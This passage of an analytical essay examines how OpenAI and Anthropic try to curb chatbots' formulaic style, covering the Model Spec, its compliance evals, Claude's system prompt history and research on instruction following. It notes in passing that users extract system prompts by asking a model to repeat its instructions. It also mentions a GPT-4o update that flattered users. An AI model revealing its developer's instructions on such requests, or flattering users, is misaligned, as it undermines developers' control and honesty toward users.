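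In the April 2025 version, the rules on clarity, professional tone, Markdown and length were all guidelines. OpenAI says it puts as many instructions as possible at this level to give users freedom and avoid being paternalistic. It still sets defaults because they make answers more predictable. Truthfulness has more protection because, OpenAI says, such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". The difference makes sense, since a user can see an unwanted list and ask for prose, but may never notice that an answer has become less truthful.

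Suppose a user writes, "Can you write a text to my mum about where to keep tomatoes?" Under the Model Spec, the assistant would decide on the layout as follows:

1. It looks for instructions that might apply. Here they are the guideline to use Markdown and the user's request.
2. It considers what the user wants as well as the literal words. The request doesn't mention formatting, but a text to one's mother is usually a sentence or two, and a phone may show the asterisks instead of bold type.
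3. It compares the levels. The user's implied wish conflicts with the guideline and ranks above it, so the guideline doesn't apply.
4. It writes something like "Keep the tomatoes on the counter, Mum, the fridge dulls the flavour."

If the Markdown rule were a user-level default, the user would have had to add "no Markdown". In OpenAI's own example about tone, a user opens with "yooooooooo", and the right reply is "Yo! What's up?" with a smiling emoji. Replying "Hello! How can I assist you today?" breaks the rules there, although it is the right reply when the user opens with "Hello."

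Guidelines are easily overridden, so they do little to restrain a model's habit of writing lists. Context can call for bullets as well as prose, and a model that already favors lists may treat an ambiguous request as calling for one. An earlier bulleted answer can also make another list more likely because the model processes it as input, even though the assistant's own messages have no authority under the Model Spec.

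### Measuring compliance

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. The test uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 clauses. In one, the developer has told the assistant to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. The model under test replies once to each conversation. GPT-5 Thinking then grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short note on what counts as compliance in that case. A reply passes if its median grade is 6 or 7.

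| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The table covers the whole document, including safety and honesty, so it can't show whether the models use fewer needless bullets. Guo and Wolfe also compare the models section by section. In almost every section, GPT-5 Thinking scored highest and GPT-4o lowest, at least 10 percentage points apart. But even a score for the style section would combine layout with tone and length. The test also has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, and Guo and Wolfe call it a low-resolution view.

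The grader can also affect the scores. GPT-5 Thinking graded its own replies and scored highest, which may partly reflect a preference for its own writing style. Soumik found that many model judges also favour formatting, and a grader with that bias could pass an answer with too many bullets. Guo and Wolfe reduced the risk by checking the grading notes against replies that people had labelled as compliant or not, but they don't report a separate check for format bias.

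According to its release notes, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 to give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". Its written rules had asked for judicious formatting at least 13 months earlier, so by the company's own account they had not been enough. In March 2026 it had also updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut down on teasers such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The notes give no counts, so they don't show how large either improvement was.

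OpenAI explains such gaps in general terms. Training can lag behind the document, can't cover every situation and may generalise in unintended ways. It can also accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the document. A grader that scores bulleted answers higher would have this effect, although OpenAI doesn't say whether that happened with GPT-5.5 Instant.

### Judging a specification by the three questions

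If a developer trains a model to follow the style rules in its specification, the change is in the weights and would remain even if the document disappeared from the web. Publishing the rules without training the model on them doesn't change its writing habits. The GPT-5.5 Instant update applied to both ChatGPT and the API, which suggests that OpenAI changed the model itself and not just ChatGPT's system prompt.

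There is little evidence on whether correcting one formulaic habit leads to another in its place. Teasers and excess bullets both needed correcting within a few months, but in different models, so one may not have replaced the other. To find out, OpenAI would have to measure how often several habits occur before and after it corrects one of them.

A specification can stop training from rewarding list-heavy writing only if raters and graders apply the rule when they choose between answers. OpenAI could test whether they do by giving them pairs of answers with identical content and different layouts, as Zhang and colleagues did, and reporting their choices with and without the rule. Its posts on the Model Spec contain no such figures.

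Changing the weights can have side effects. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI's automated monitoring detected more content flags. OpenAI didn't explain in the release note how the two were connected.

### What Anthropic and Google publish

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the constitution for Claude that it released in January 2026, which is mainly about values and judgment. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to meet standards that users expect but don't state, which can include a suitable layout. Anthropic gives detailed instructions on bullets in Claude's system prompts, which the next section covers.

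Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app deal mainly with harmful content. Google's advice on style is in its developer documentation, which describes Gemini 3 as less verbose by default than earlier models. Developers who want a chattier assistant have to ask for one in the prompt.

### Settings for users and API customers

ChatGPT users can change the default style in the Personalization menu, where they choose a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. One control sets the use of headers and lists to "More", "Default" or "Less". OpenAI has committed never to let personalisation in ChatGPT override anything above the guideline level, so these controls are possible partly because style is at that level, the lowest in the hierarchy.

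Developers can change the default style that users adjust. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in what it called a "Personality System Prompt Update", so a user who had left every setting alone would have received a different style.

Users can also write custom instructions, which ChatGPT takes into account in every conversation. Many users had long complained that it kept using em dashes after they told it to stop. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would now follow a custom instruction against them. He gave no success rate, and the claim covered only users who write that instruction.

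OpenAI introduced a verbosity parameter for API customers with GPT-5 in August 2025. It can be set to low, medium or high, but explicit instructions take priority over it. If a user asks for a five-paragraph essay, the model should still write five paragraphs, but a lower setting makes each one shorter. The older token limit cuts the text off at a set length, even in the middle of a sentence. The Model Spec therefore calls for telling the model about any unusual token limit, so that it can divide a long task into parts.

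Anthropic added styles to Claude in November 2024. Users could pick a preset such as Formal, Concise or Explanatory, or have Claude create a style from samples of their writing. Samples can convey habits that are hard to put into rules, such as a person's usual sentence length, but they would also pass on the person's clichés.

Settings do as badly on the first of the three questions as the instruction that Freeburg tested. The default style returns when the user resets the settings or opens a different product.

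Substitutes are a particular risk with settings that control only one feature. At low verbosity, the tomato answer might shrink to three short bullets, which would satisfy the setting but leave the layout just as formulaic. None of the companies has published counts of how often this happens.

A style setting also doesn't change the reward used in training. Developers could still use people's choices of setting as evidence in the next round of training, since someone who asks for fewer lists has thought about the question more directly than someone who picks the better-looking of two answers. But the people who change the setting are probably those most annoyed by the default, so developers couldn't assume that other users agree with them.

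## System-prompt instructions against bullets and stock phrases

A company can put style rules in its app's system prompt, where they affect the answers every user gets, whereas a style setting affects only the user who picks it. Anthropic has put such rules in Claude's system prompts since at least July 2024. It publishes most of the prompts' text with dates, so outsiders can see which habits it tried to suppress and when it dropped each rule.

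Anthropic's *System prompts*, the index to these pages, explains that the prompt supplies current information, such as the date, and encourages certain behaviours. Anthropic revises the prompts from time to time, sometimes without releasing a new model. They don't apply to the API, so a business that builds its own product on Claude starts without these rules. Anthropic offers the pages in several languages, so some titles aren't in English, but the prompts always are.

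Simon Willison, a programmer who archives the prompts, points out that the versions Anthropic publishes leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools (Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*). A rule in a prompt is also only indirect evidence of the habit it forbids. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests that a prompt can often be read as a list of things a model did before someone told it to stop, but such a list doesn't show how often the model did them or whether it stopped.

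### From "Certainly!" to a ban on bullets

The oldest prompts in the collection date from 12 July 2024, and Anthropic published them that August. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, quotes the style rule for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic told the model to respond directly, without "unnecessary affirmations or filler phrases" such as "Certainly!", "Of course!", "Absolutely!", "Great!" and "Sure!". GPT-4 Turbo favoured these affirmative openers in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Anthropic also told Claude specifically not to start a response with "Certainly" in any way, perhaps because the general rule wasn't enough to stop that word.

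With Claude 4, in May 2025, Anthropic turned to layout. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had the same style rules, and three passages dealt with lists:

- In casual, emotional or advice-driven conversations, Claude should write sentences or paragraphs and avoid lists.
- In reports, documents, technical documentation and explanations, it should write prose with no bullets, numbered lists or excessive bold text anywhere, unless the user asked for a list or ranking.
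- In general, it should fit the format to the topic.

If Claude used bullets, each had to be at least one or two sentences long. Lists within a paragraph were supposed to read like "some things include: x, y, and z". Anthropic gave no reason for any of these rules. The main rule was badly worded, since it forbade lists in reports and explanations "or unless" the user asked for one. The error was still there in January 2026.

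The Claude 4 prompt also added a rule that Claude should never begin by calling a question, idea or observation good, great, fascinating or any other positive adjective. It dropped the older rule against "Certainly".

In autumn 2025, Anthropic dropped the rule against opening with praise from the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It kept the ban on bullets in reports and explanations, but added an exception that let users in casual chats get a list by asking for one. It also added an instruction to use only the bold text and headers needed to make an answer clear.

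### A separate section on lists

By November 2025, Anthropic had so many rules about lists that it gave them their own section of the system prompt. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) contains two versions of this section. Both require Claude to comply whenever a user asks for minimal formatting. Both also forbid bullets when Claude declines a request, because "the additional care and attention can help soften the blow". This was the first reason Anthropic had given for a rule about bullets.

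Two paragraphs in the section conflicted. One allowed lists when an answer was multifaceted and lists were essential to express it clearly, while the other banned them from explanations. If a user asked for an explanation of how five kinds of visa differ, the first paragraph would allow a list and the second would forbid it.

In the November version, Anthropic also told Claude to leave a blank line before every list so that it would display properly, an instruction it had removed by 18 January 2026. The instruction suggests that, six months after the ban on bullets in reports, Claude was still writing lists often enough for their display to matter.

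In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first generally available model in a tier above Opus. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) has a shorter section on lists, at about 160 words compared with 265 for Opus 4.5. Anthropic fixed the badly worded sentence but kept the ban on bullets in reports and explanations. It dropped the line about users who ask for minimal formatting and a separate rule limiting emojis.

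### Lists return and some words go

The main change of direction came with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes the first version of the model's prompt, dated 24 July 2026. The prompt's only rule on lists is one sentence, which allows them when the user asks or when the content is "multifaceted enough that they help with clarity". For Fable 5, lists had to be essential for clarity. Anthropic also removed the ban on bullets in reports, the minimum length for a bullet, and the limit on bold text and headers.

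The same prompt told Claude to avoid saying "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward". Anthropic explained that Claude is honest by default and can state its point directly, and that these words "come off as disingenuous". Willison found the same ban, without the explanation, in the earlier prompt for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Anthropic removed the ban for Opus 4.7 in April and added a request for shorter answers.

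Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) followed on 1 September. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared it with the Fable 5 prompt and found two additions on style: the ban on the three words and a request for brief, focused answers. Both had been in the Opus 5 prompt more than five weeks earlier.

Drew Breunig, who has compared several generations of Claude's prompts on his website, describes further changes to the rules on lists in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026). He worked from a leaked copy, in which Anthropic permits lists when they help with clarity, as it did for Opus 5. Anthropic also restores the promise that Claude will avoid formatting when a user asks it to, and keeps the rule against bullets in refusals. It tells Claude to use no formatting in friendly, personal or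 emotional chats, because formatting makes them feel more formal.

Anthropic revised the Opus 5 prompt on 30 October 2026. A new paragraph told Claude to write plainly, "the way a knowledgeable person would talk", and to avoid five habits that it considered mannered:

- putting an aside between em dashes
- sentences of the "not X, but Y" type
- holding back the point of a sentence until after a colon, as in "The fridge has one drawback: flavour"
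- inventing a term and putting it in scare quotes, such as calling a tomato's time on the counter its "resting phase"
- using stock phrases, with "worth noting" and "honest caveat" as examples

Claude should also prefer short, direct sentences to "compressed or clever phrasing". Another new instruction was to avoid repeating parts of the user's message, since this can seem rude. The next revision, on 9 November, left all of this unchanged and mainly expanded the guidance for users deciding how to vote.

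### From layout to sentences

The table shows which of five rules appeared in six of these prompts.

| Prompt | No bullets in reports | Limit on bold text | No praise as an opener | No "genuinely" or "honestly" | No "not X, but Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Opus 4.5 (January 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
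| Fable 5 (June 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Opus 5 (November 2026) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The Fable 5 prompt had about 160 words on lists and none on particular words or sentence patterns. The November prompt for Opus 5 has 21 words on lists and about 85 on wording.

The formulaic tomato answer shows how much the rules have changed. Under the May 2025 prompt, "Great question!" broke the rule on praise and the bullets broke the rule on explanations, but no rule prohibited "Storing tomatoes isn't just about freshness, it's about flavour". Under the November 2026 prompt, that sentence is the clearest violation. The bullets are arguably acceptable because the answer covers three kinds of tomato, and no specific rule mentions praise or bold labels. The general request to write like a knowledgeable person talking might exclude them,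 but it leaves more room for interpretation than a specific rule would.

The newer rules are also harder to check. A program can find almost every bullet, and search patterns can catch many "not X, but Y" sentences. But deciding whether a phrase is compressed or clever takes judgement, and Shaib and colleagues found that even professional editors disagree about which texts are slop.

Anthropic hasn't explained the shift, which may have more than one cause. It may have concluded that its rules on lists were too strict, or that its newer models no longer needed them. The newer models may also have had new writing habits, or users may have complained more about wording. Willison calls the overuse of words like "genuinely" a common complaint about Claude.

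Anthropic's prompt contains some of the habits it bans. The November text puts an aside between em dashes in a passage on export controls. It describes a user's party or ideology as "context, not the answer", which is similar to "not X, but Y". Anthropic also instructs Claude to give no verdict on what is "genuinely contested", although "genuinely" is one of the three banned words.

Such lapses could matter, since wording in a prompt can carry over into the answers. Willison asked Claude for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, a request Anthropic had used as an example in the Fable 5.1 prompt. Claude instead offered a "grinning comet-tailed skateboarding axolotl", repeating Anthropic's sample reply almost word for word. Because the request matched the example, the test doesn't show that stray em dashes in a prompt lead to more of them in ordinary answers.

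### Are the instructions temporary fixes?

Breunig compares many of the instructions in these prompts to a software company's hot fix, a quick repair that holds until a proper one is ready. He argues that when Anthropic notices a bad habit in a finished model, it adds a line to the prompt, then trains the habit out of the next model and deletes the line.

Breunig's evidence is the change from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4. Anthropic had told Claude 3.7 to count letters one at a time, to quote every condition of a classic puzzle before solving it, and to avoid hackneyed imagery in poems. Anthropic removed all three instructions from the Claude 4 prompt. When Breunig asked Claude 4 how many times R appears in "strawberry", it answered correctly. He concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly dealt with these problems through reinforcement learning.

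Willison's tests at the time gave mixed results. Sonnet 4 counted letters correctly both in Anthropic's app and through the API, where it had no system prompt. But it failed a puzzle in which a male surgeon, identified as a boy's father, says he can't operate on his son. Sonnet 4 replied that the boy must have two fathers, apparently because the puzzle resembled a well-known riddle in which the surgeon is the mother. The model still failed when Willison restored the deleted instruction, so Anthropic may have dropped it because it no longer helped. These were only a few informal trials, but they show that removing an instruction doesn't prove the underlying problem was fixed.

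Among the style rules, the ban on opening with praise fits Breunig's theory best. He traced it to a GPT-4o update that flattered users so heavily that it publicly embarrassed OpenAI. That was about a month before Claude 4 came out, which he thought was too late for Anthropic to retrain. The rule disappeared with Sonnet 4.5 about four months later, and none of the later prompts in the table has it. But Anthropic hasn't published counts of how often each model opens with praise, so outsiders can't tell whether the habit went away too.

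Anthropic removed the ban on "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" from the system prompt for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer had the habit of using these words. Three months later, Anthropic restored the ban in the prompt for Opus 5. Training may have reduced the habit in Opus 4.7 without changing its cause, so it reappeared in Opus 5. The habit may also never have gone away.

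Breunig thought the ban on "honestly" was new in Fable 5.1. He suggested that the word's overuse had been hard to train out of the model, or that Anthropic had noticed it too late. Anthropic probably didn't notice too late, because it had banned the word in February and Fable 5.1's training data run to June. The overuse may have been hard to train out, or Anthropic may have considered a line in the prompt good enough.

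The ban on bullets in reports also seems to have been more than a quick fix, since it lasted at least 13 months and appeared in the prompts of seven models, from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 to Fable 5. Anthropic then replaced it with a more permissive rule instead of leaving the subject to training, which suggests that the company had changed its mind about how much Claude should use lists.

Developers may also delete instructions to save space, since the model has to process the prompt in every conversation. Breunig put the whole Claude 4 prompt, including tool instructions, at about 23,000 tokens, or more than 11% of the text the model could handle at once. The style rules made up only a few hundred words of this, so removing them saved little space.

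Anthropic says it updates the prompts to improve Claude's responses and doesn't describe any of the rules as temporary. Breunig's theory probably explains some deletions, such as the removal of the instruction on counting letters. Showing that it explains the others would require testing each model with and without the deleted instruction.

### Did the ban on bullets produce bullet-like paragraphs?

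Breunig's second argument concerns a side effect. He calls Fable 5 and Opus 5 terrible writers that "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing short, curt points into dense paragraphs. He blames this partly on a system prompt that discouraged bullets without explaining why. Applied to the tomato question, the style might look like this:

> Unripe tomatoes: counter, until they ripen. Ripe ones: fridge, a few extra days. Cut ones: fridge, always.

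The bullets and bold type are gone, but the three items remain, with nothing connecting them. The passage still doesn't mention that cold dulls the flavour. If this is typical of Fable 5, it would be a clear case of substitution.

Anthropic told Claude to leave out bullets and run the items together in a sentence, but didn't ask for the reasons, contrasts and connecting words that usually distinguish a paragraph from a list. A model could therefore comply by just deleting the bullet marks and line breaks.

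Breunig also thinks the newest models follow instructions more literally. Anthropic advises people using Fable 5 to simplify or delete detailed instructions they wrote for older models. In Fable 5.1's search instructions, Anthropic replaced recommended numbers of searches with a request to use as many as needed. If Breunig is right, the same ban could have done little harm in Opus 4 but more in Fable 5.

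However, Opus 5 is evidence against Breunig's explanation. When he wrote in September 2026, the only published prompt for Opus 5 was the July version, which permits lists and doesn't ban bullets in reports. The ban can't have caused Opus 5's style unless it was in an unpublished part of the prompt.

A request for brevity could also cause the clipped style, since a writer trying to be brief may drop connecting words first. In July, Anthropic told Opus 5 to keep its answers "focused, brief, and concise" but did not ban bullets. In Fable 5's prompt, Anthropic banned bullets but said only that casual replies can be short. If both models really write in the same clipped way, their training is a more likely cause than either instruction, although the two prompts could have led to similar results in different ways.

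Breunig gives no samples or counts, so his description is one reader's impression. Anthropic's revision of 30 October gives it some support, since the company probably would not have warned Opus 5 against compressed phrasing if the model never used it. By then, the published prompt had permitted lists for three months. Anthropic's remedy of telling the model to prefer short, direct sentences could backfire by producing a string of curt ones.

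A researcher could test the argument by giving Fable 5 the same questions through the API in three conditions: with the published prompt, with that prompt minus its lists section, and with no system prompt. If Breunig is right, responses in the first condition should have the most sentence fragments and the fewest connecting words such as "because".

### What other companies disclose

No comparable history exists for other assistants. According to Willison, Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the system prompts of its chat products in April 2026. OpenAI's release note on its January 2026 personality update, for instance, didn't include the wording of the new system prompt.

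Users often extract prompts by asking a model to repeat its instructions, and some of these copies are accurate. For example, the ban on "genuinely" is worded identically in Breunig's leaked copy and on Anthropic's page. When a company doesn't publish its prompts, outsiders have no official text to compare with a leak. They also can't easily tell whether a rule is missing because the company never wrote it or because the copy is incomplete.

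### What the prompts leave in place

A customer who uses Claude through the API without writing similar rules gets whatever style training produced. Anthropic could measure how much the app's prompt changes that style by comparing the same model with and without it. It did this for safety when it evaluated Opus 5, and found that the prompt's safety instructions further improved the model's handling of harmful requests. It hasn't published a similar comparison for bullets or stock phrases.

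A habit may return even while the prompt is still there. In the 2025 prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". To counter this, Anthropic's software can add reminders to the end of a user's message.

The prompts contain several hints, besides Breunig's, that models replace a banned phrase with something similar. Anthropic banned "Certainly!" as an opener in 2024 and praise in the same position in 2025. It banned "honestly" for Opus 5 in July 2026 and added "honest caveat" three months later. In both cases, the similar wording was common enough to need its own rule. But the first two rules applied to different models, and "honest caveat" may have been common before July. Only counts from before and after each change could show whether the ban caused the substitution.

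A system prompt also doesn't change the training reward. Under Breunig's theory, it could still lead to a lasting change, because the people who train the next model can see from the app's rules what to correct in training. The return of the ban on "genuinely" suggests that, for at least one habit, the correction was incomplete or didn't last.

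## How reliably models follow style instructions

Anthropic hasn't published how often Claude follows the style rules in its prompts, but researchers have tested similar rules on many models. A single clear rule can work very well, as Freeburg's ban on markdown did. Models comply less often when the rule goes against a strong habit, when the prompt contains many other rules, or when the conversation is long.

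### Habit against instruction

An instruction changes the model's input but not its weights, so the trained habit still affects every token. Even a strong instruction can therefore fail somewhere in a long answer. Suppose an answer has eight places where a list could begin, and the model has a 20% chance of starting one at each place. About 83% of its answers will contain a list. If an instruction lowers the chance to 2%, about 15% still will. Once a list has started, it will probably continue, as Mahapatra observed.

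### Do prohibitions backfire?

Many style rules are prohibitions. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts found in software, reports that about 31% contain at least one negative instruction.

Doubts about whether models obey prohibitions go back to early chat models. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, named the problem after the idea that telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. Their system prompts told the model to avoid one subject and discuss a related one, such as British universities instead of American ones. The test conversations led towards the banned subject, and GPT-4 checked whether the model's next reply mentioned it.

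| Model | Mentions without the rule | Mentions with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The rule didn't reduce mentions by the two OpenHermes models, and may have slightly increased the smaller one's, but it cut GPT-4's by more than half. Castricato and colleagues then used DPO to train the OpenHermes models on pairs of replies, one that mentioned the banned subject and a revised one that didn't. After training, mentions fell to 17% and 15% with the rule in place but stayed at 34% without it, so the models had learned to obey the rule without changing their default behavior.

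Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested bans on single words with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each of the 2,500 prompts had one obvious answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and the instruction forbade exactly that word. Rana measured the probability $P_0$ that the model would give the word without the ban, then drew 16 answers per prompt with the ban in place. This curve fitted the results:

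$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2.95 - 2.76P_0}}$$

So a word with a $P_0$ of 0.5 would appear in about 17% of answers despite the ban. In the actual samples, the model broke the ban 5% of the time when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and 44% of the time when it was at least 0.8. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

Banning a word made it more likely in 27% of the prompts where the ban failed and in 13% of those where it worked. When $P_0$ was below 0.2, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.02 in the 942 prompts where it worked, but raised it by an average of 0.41 in the 62 where it failed. These averages imply that banning words the model was unlikely to use did not lower their probability overall.

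Rana also looked at where the habit and the instruction compete inside Qwen2.5-7B, and found that the ban succeeded or failed in the last six of the model's 28 layers. For words with a high $P_0$, the final layer's feed-forward network added 12.4 to the word's logit when the ban failed and 9.7 when it worked. The layer's attention part, which brings in information from earlier text such as the instruction, subtracted only 0.8 when the ban failed and 1.2 when it worked.

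These results come from one independent researcher's work on one small model. They may exaggerate how hard style rules are to follow, because Rana banned the correct answer, whereas a sentence usually loses nothing without "genuinely". Bans also seem more likely to backfire for words than for layout, since a prompt has to include a word to ban it but can ban bullet points without using any.

Neither experiment shows that positive instructions work better than bans. Rana tested only bans, while Castricato and colleagues combined a ban with a positive alternative in the same prompt. Freeburg's successful instruction also combined the two.

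### What happens as rules accumulate

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, asked models for advice on everyday questions and gave them one to twenty rules to follow at once. The rules included "exactly 5 bullets", a 50-word limit and a ban on "however", and a program checked whether each answer followed them. The table shows the average share of rules followed.

| Model | 1 rule | 5 rules | 16 rules | 20 rules |
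|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% |

Part of this decline was unavoidable. Anand and Chattaraj drew the rules at random from a pool of 22, and 15 of the 231 possible pairs contradict each other, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. A set of 20 rules contains about 12 of these pairs on average. One rule required JSON, a data format for programs, which conflicts with nine other rules. In one set of eight rules, GPT-5-mini followed the JSON rule and broke four of the others. The scores for 16 and 20 rules are therefore a poor guide to how well models follow a prompt that has been checked for contradictions.

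Compatible rules also interfered with each other. In one test, models were asked for exactly five bullets and a section headed "Assumptions", and no answer had both. Anand and Chattaraj report such conflicts in about 12% of compatible pairs, although that figure is outside their 95% interval of 4.6% to 11.6%.

Compliance with rules on format and length fell most as the number of rules grew, and compliance with rules on wording fell least. This suggests that bullets are hard to control when there are many rules, but the format rules included the one on JSON, which accounts for many of the contradictions.

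*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found a steeper fall in compliance with a limit on characters per line in program code. When that was the only style rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to the limit 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 did so 97% of the time. With five other rules added, the figures were 20% and 2%. Both models are now old, but the Anand and Chattaraj results show that newer ones have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

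*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with between 10 and 160 rules on things like word counts, forbidden words and the number of paragraphs. By 80 rules, none of the models produced a single answer that followed them all. This is a strict test, because a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a perfect answer to 80 rules less than 2% of the time. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, also found that writing the rules in markdown, plain text, prose or a table made little difference. Moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped some models and hurt others.

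Many companies give an assistant a dozen rules of all kinds. The real instructions collected for *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and models rarely follow the longest instructions perfectly. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that compliance drops distinctly for nearly all models beyond 15 constraints, and that Claude and Gemini tended to follow rules near the end of a list more often than earlier ones.

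Developers can recover some of the loss. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy identify conflict between instructions as an important cause of the decline. Their method, which works on the answer after the model has written it, raised compliance by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten. Anand and Chattaraj instead had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the rules by grouping related ones, merging duplicates and stating which rule takes priority in a conflict. Across sets of 8 to 20 rules, this raised compliance by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but didn't help Sonnet itself.

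### Long conversations

*Instruction Capacity* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that models follow even a single constraint less well as a conversation goes on. Accuracy with one constraint fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. It fell by more than 38% with several constraints, and by more than 40% when the user introduced them one after another.

Compliance with a style instruction is likely to fade somewhat over a long conversation. After twenty turns, a one-line rule at the top of the prompt is a tiny part of the text, and any earlier lapse in that text makes another more likely. *Instruction Capacity* reports that repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance, in many cases to between 90% and 100%. Anthropic uses the same idea when it adds reminders to long chats.

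How soon compliance starts to fade is less certain. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) mentions a claim that compliance collapses between the fifth and twentieth turns, but traces it to an illustrative example in a blog post. Newer models may do better. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* claims that the model applies a user's preferences throughout tasks that last for days, while earlier models sometimes needed reminding. The document gives no figures.

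### Costs in variety and accuracy

A rule that changes how an answer looks might also make it less varied or less accurate. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found that a different kind of format, the chat template, reduces variety. A chat template is the set of hidden markers that software places around messages to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

Yun and colleagues gave five small models the same requests with and without the template. For questions and stories, they collected ten answers to each of 512 prompts and measured how much the answers to one prompt differed in meaning. For open-ended requests, such as a random news item, they generated 1,024 answers and measured how widely the topics varied. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. Removing the template doubled Llama-3-8B's variety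 score on one story-completion task, from 0.19 to 0.38. With the template, most of the random news items in one test were about science.

Replacing the chat markers with plain labels for the user and the assistant restored only part of the variety in the answers. Yun and colleagues suggest that models associate the chat layout with the narrow range of answers they learned in training, so a few tokens of that layout are enough to narrow the answers again. They didn't test style rules, so their results don't show that a rule such as "no bullets" makes answers less varied.

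When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a model in one format and tested it in another, the mismatch affected accuracy on maths problems and instruction following but hardly at all on factual questions. *When Instructions Multiply* is more relevant to style rules because its models had to write working programs while following a style guide. As the number of rules increased, the models broke more of them but largely kept their programming ability. None of these experiments measured whether an assistant makes more mistakes when a prompt forbids lists.

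### Anthropic's prompting advice

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use Claude, recommends telling Claude what to do rather than what not to do. Its example replaces "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs". It also recommends writing the prompt in the style the developer wants in the answer, because removing markdown from a prompt can reduce the markdown in the answer. Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* gave the same advice in August 2025.

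Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for a rule. Instead of "NEVER use ellipses", it suggests explaining that text-to-speech software will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. Claude can then apply the reason to cases the rule doesn't mention.

Anthropic doesn't publish the tests behind this advice, and outside evidence covers little of it. Rana's results support the worry about naming a forbidden word, but Rana didn't test positive wording for comparison. Eliav varied the style of the prompt but measured whether models obeyed the rules, not whether a bulleted prompt led to bulleted answers. None of the studies above compared rules given with reasons to rules given without them. The best-supported measures are removing conflicts between rules and repeating an important rule late in a long conversation.

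Anthropic also departs from its own advice. The guide's sample prompt for reducing markdown includes the goal of readable, flowing text, but it also contains "DO NOT use ordered lists" and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points". Developers may need prohibitions as well as positive instructions, since "write in prose" leaves it unclear whether an occasional list is allowed.

### One rule in three wordings

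Suppose a company runs a cooking assistant that answers the question about tomatoes. Its developer could start with a ban:

> Do not use bullet points or bold text.

This is easy to check, but it leaves many substitutes. The assistant could write a numbered list, or three separate lines that begin "Unripe tomatoes:", "Ripe tomatoes:" and "Cut tomatoes:". A positive version describes the layout the developer wants:

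> Answer in paragraphs of complete sentences.

That excludes the numbered list and the labelled lines. It would also put a recipe with twelve steps into paragraphs, which is inconvenient for someone reading it at the stove. Adding a reason gives the model a way to handle such cases:

> Our app reads answers aloud while people cook, so write complete sentences that are easy to follow by ear.

The assistant could now work out that it should avoid tables and web addresses, which the other versions don't mention. For the recipe, it could introduce each step with "next" or "after that". But the reason has to be true. If half the users read the answers on a screen, the instruction would take away a numbered list that they would find useful.

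The developer could test these predictions by sending the same hundred questions with each wording and counting the lists in the responses. The count would show whether the model complied, but not whether it left out a list the user needed, so someone would also have to try following the recipes.

### Why Anthropic shortened Claude Code's prompt

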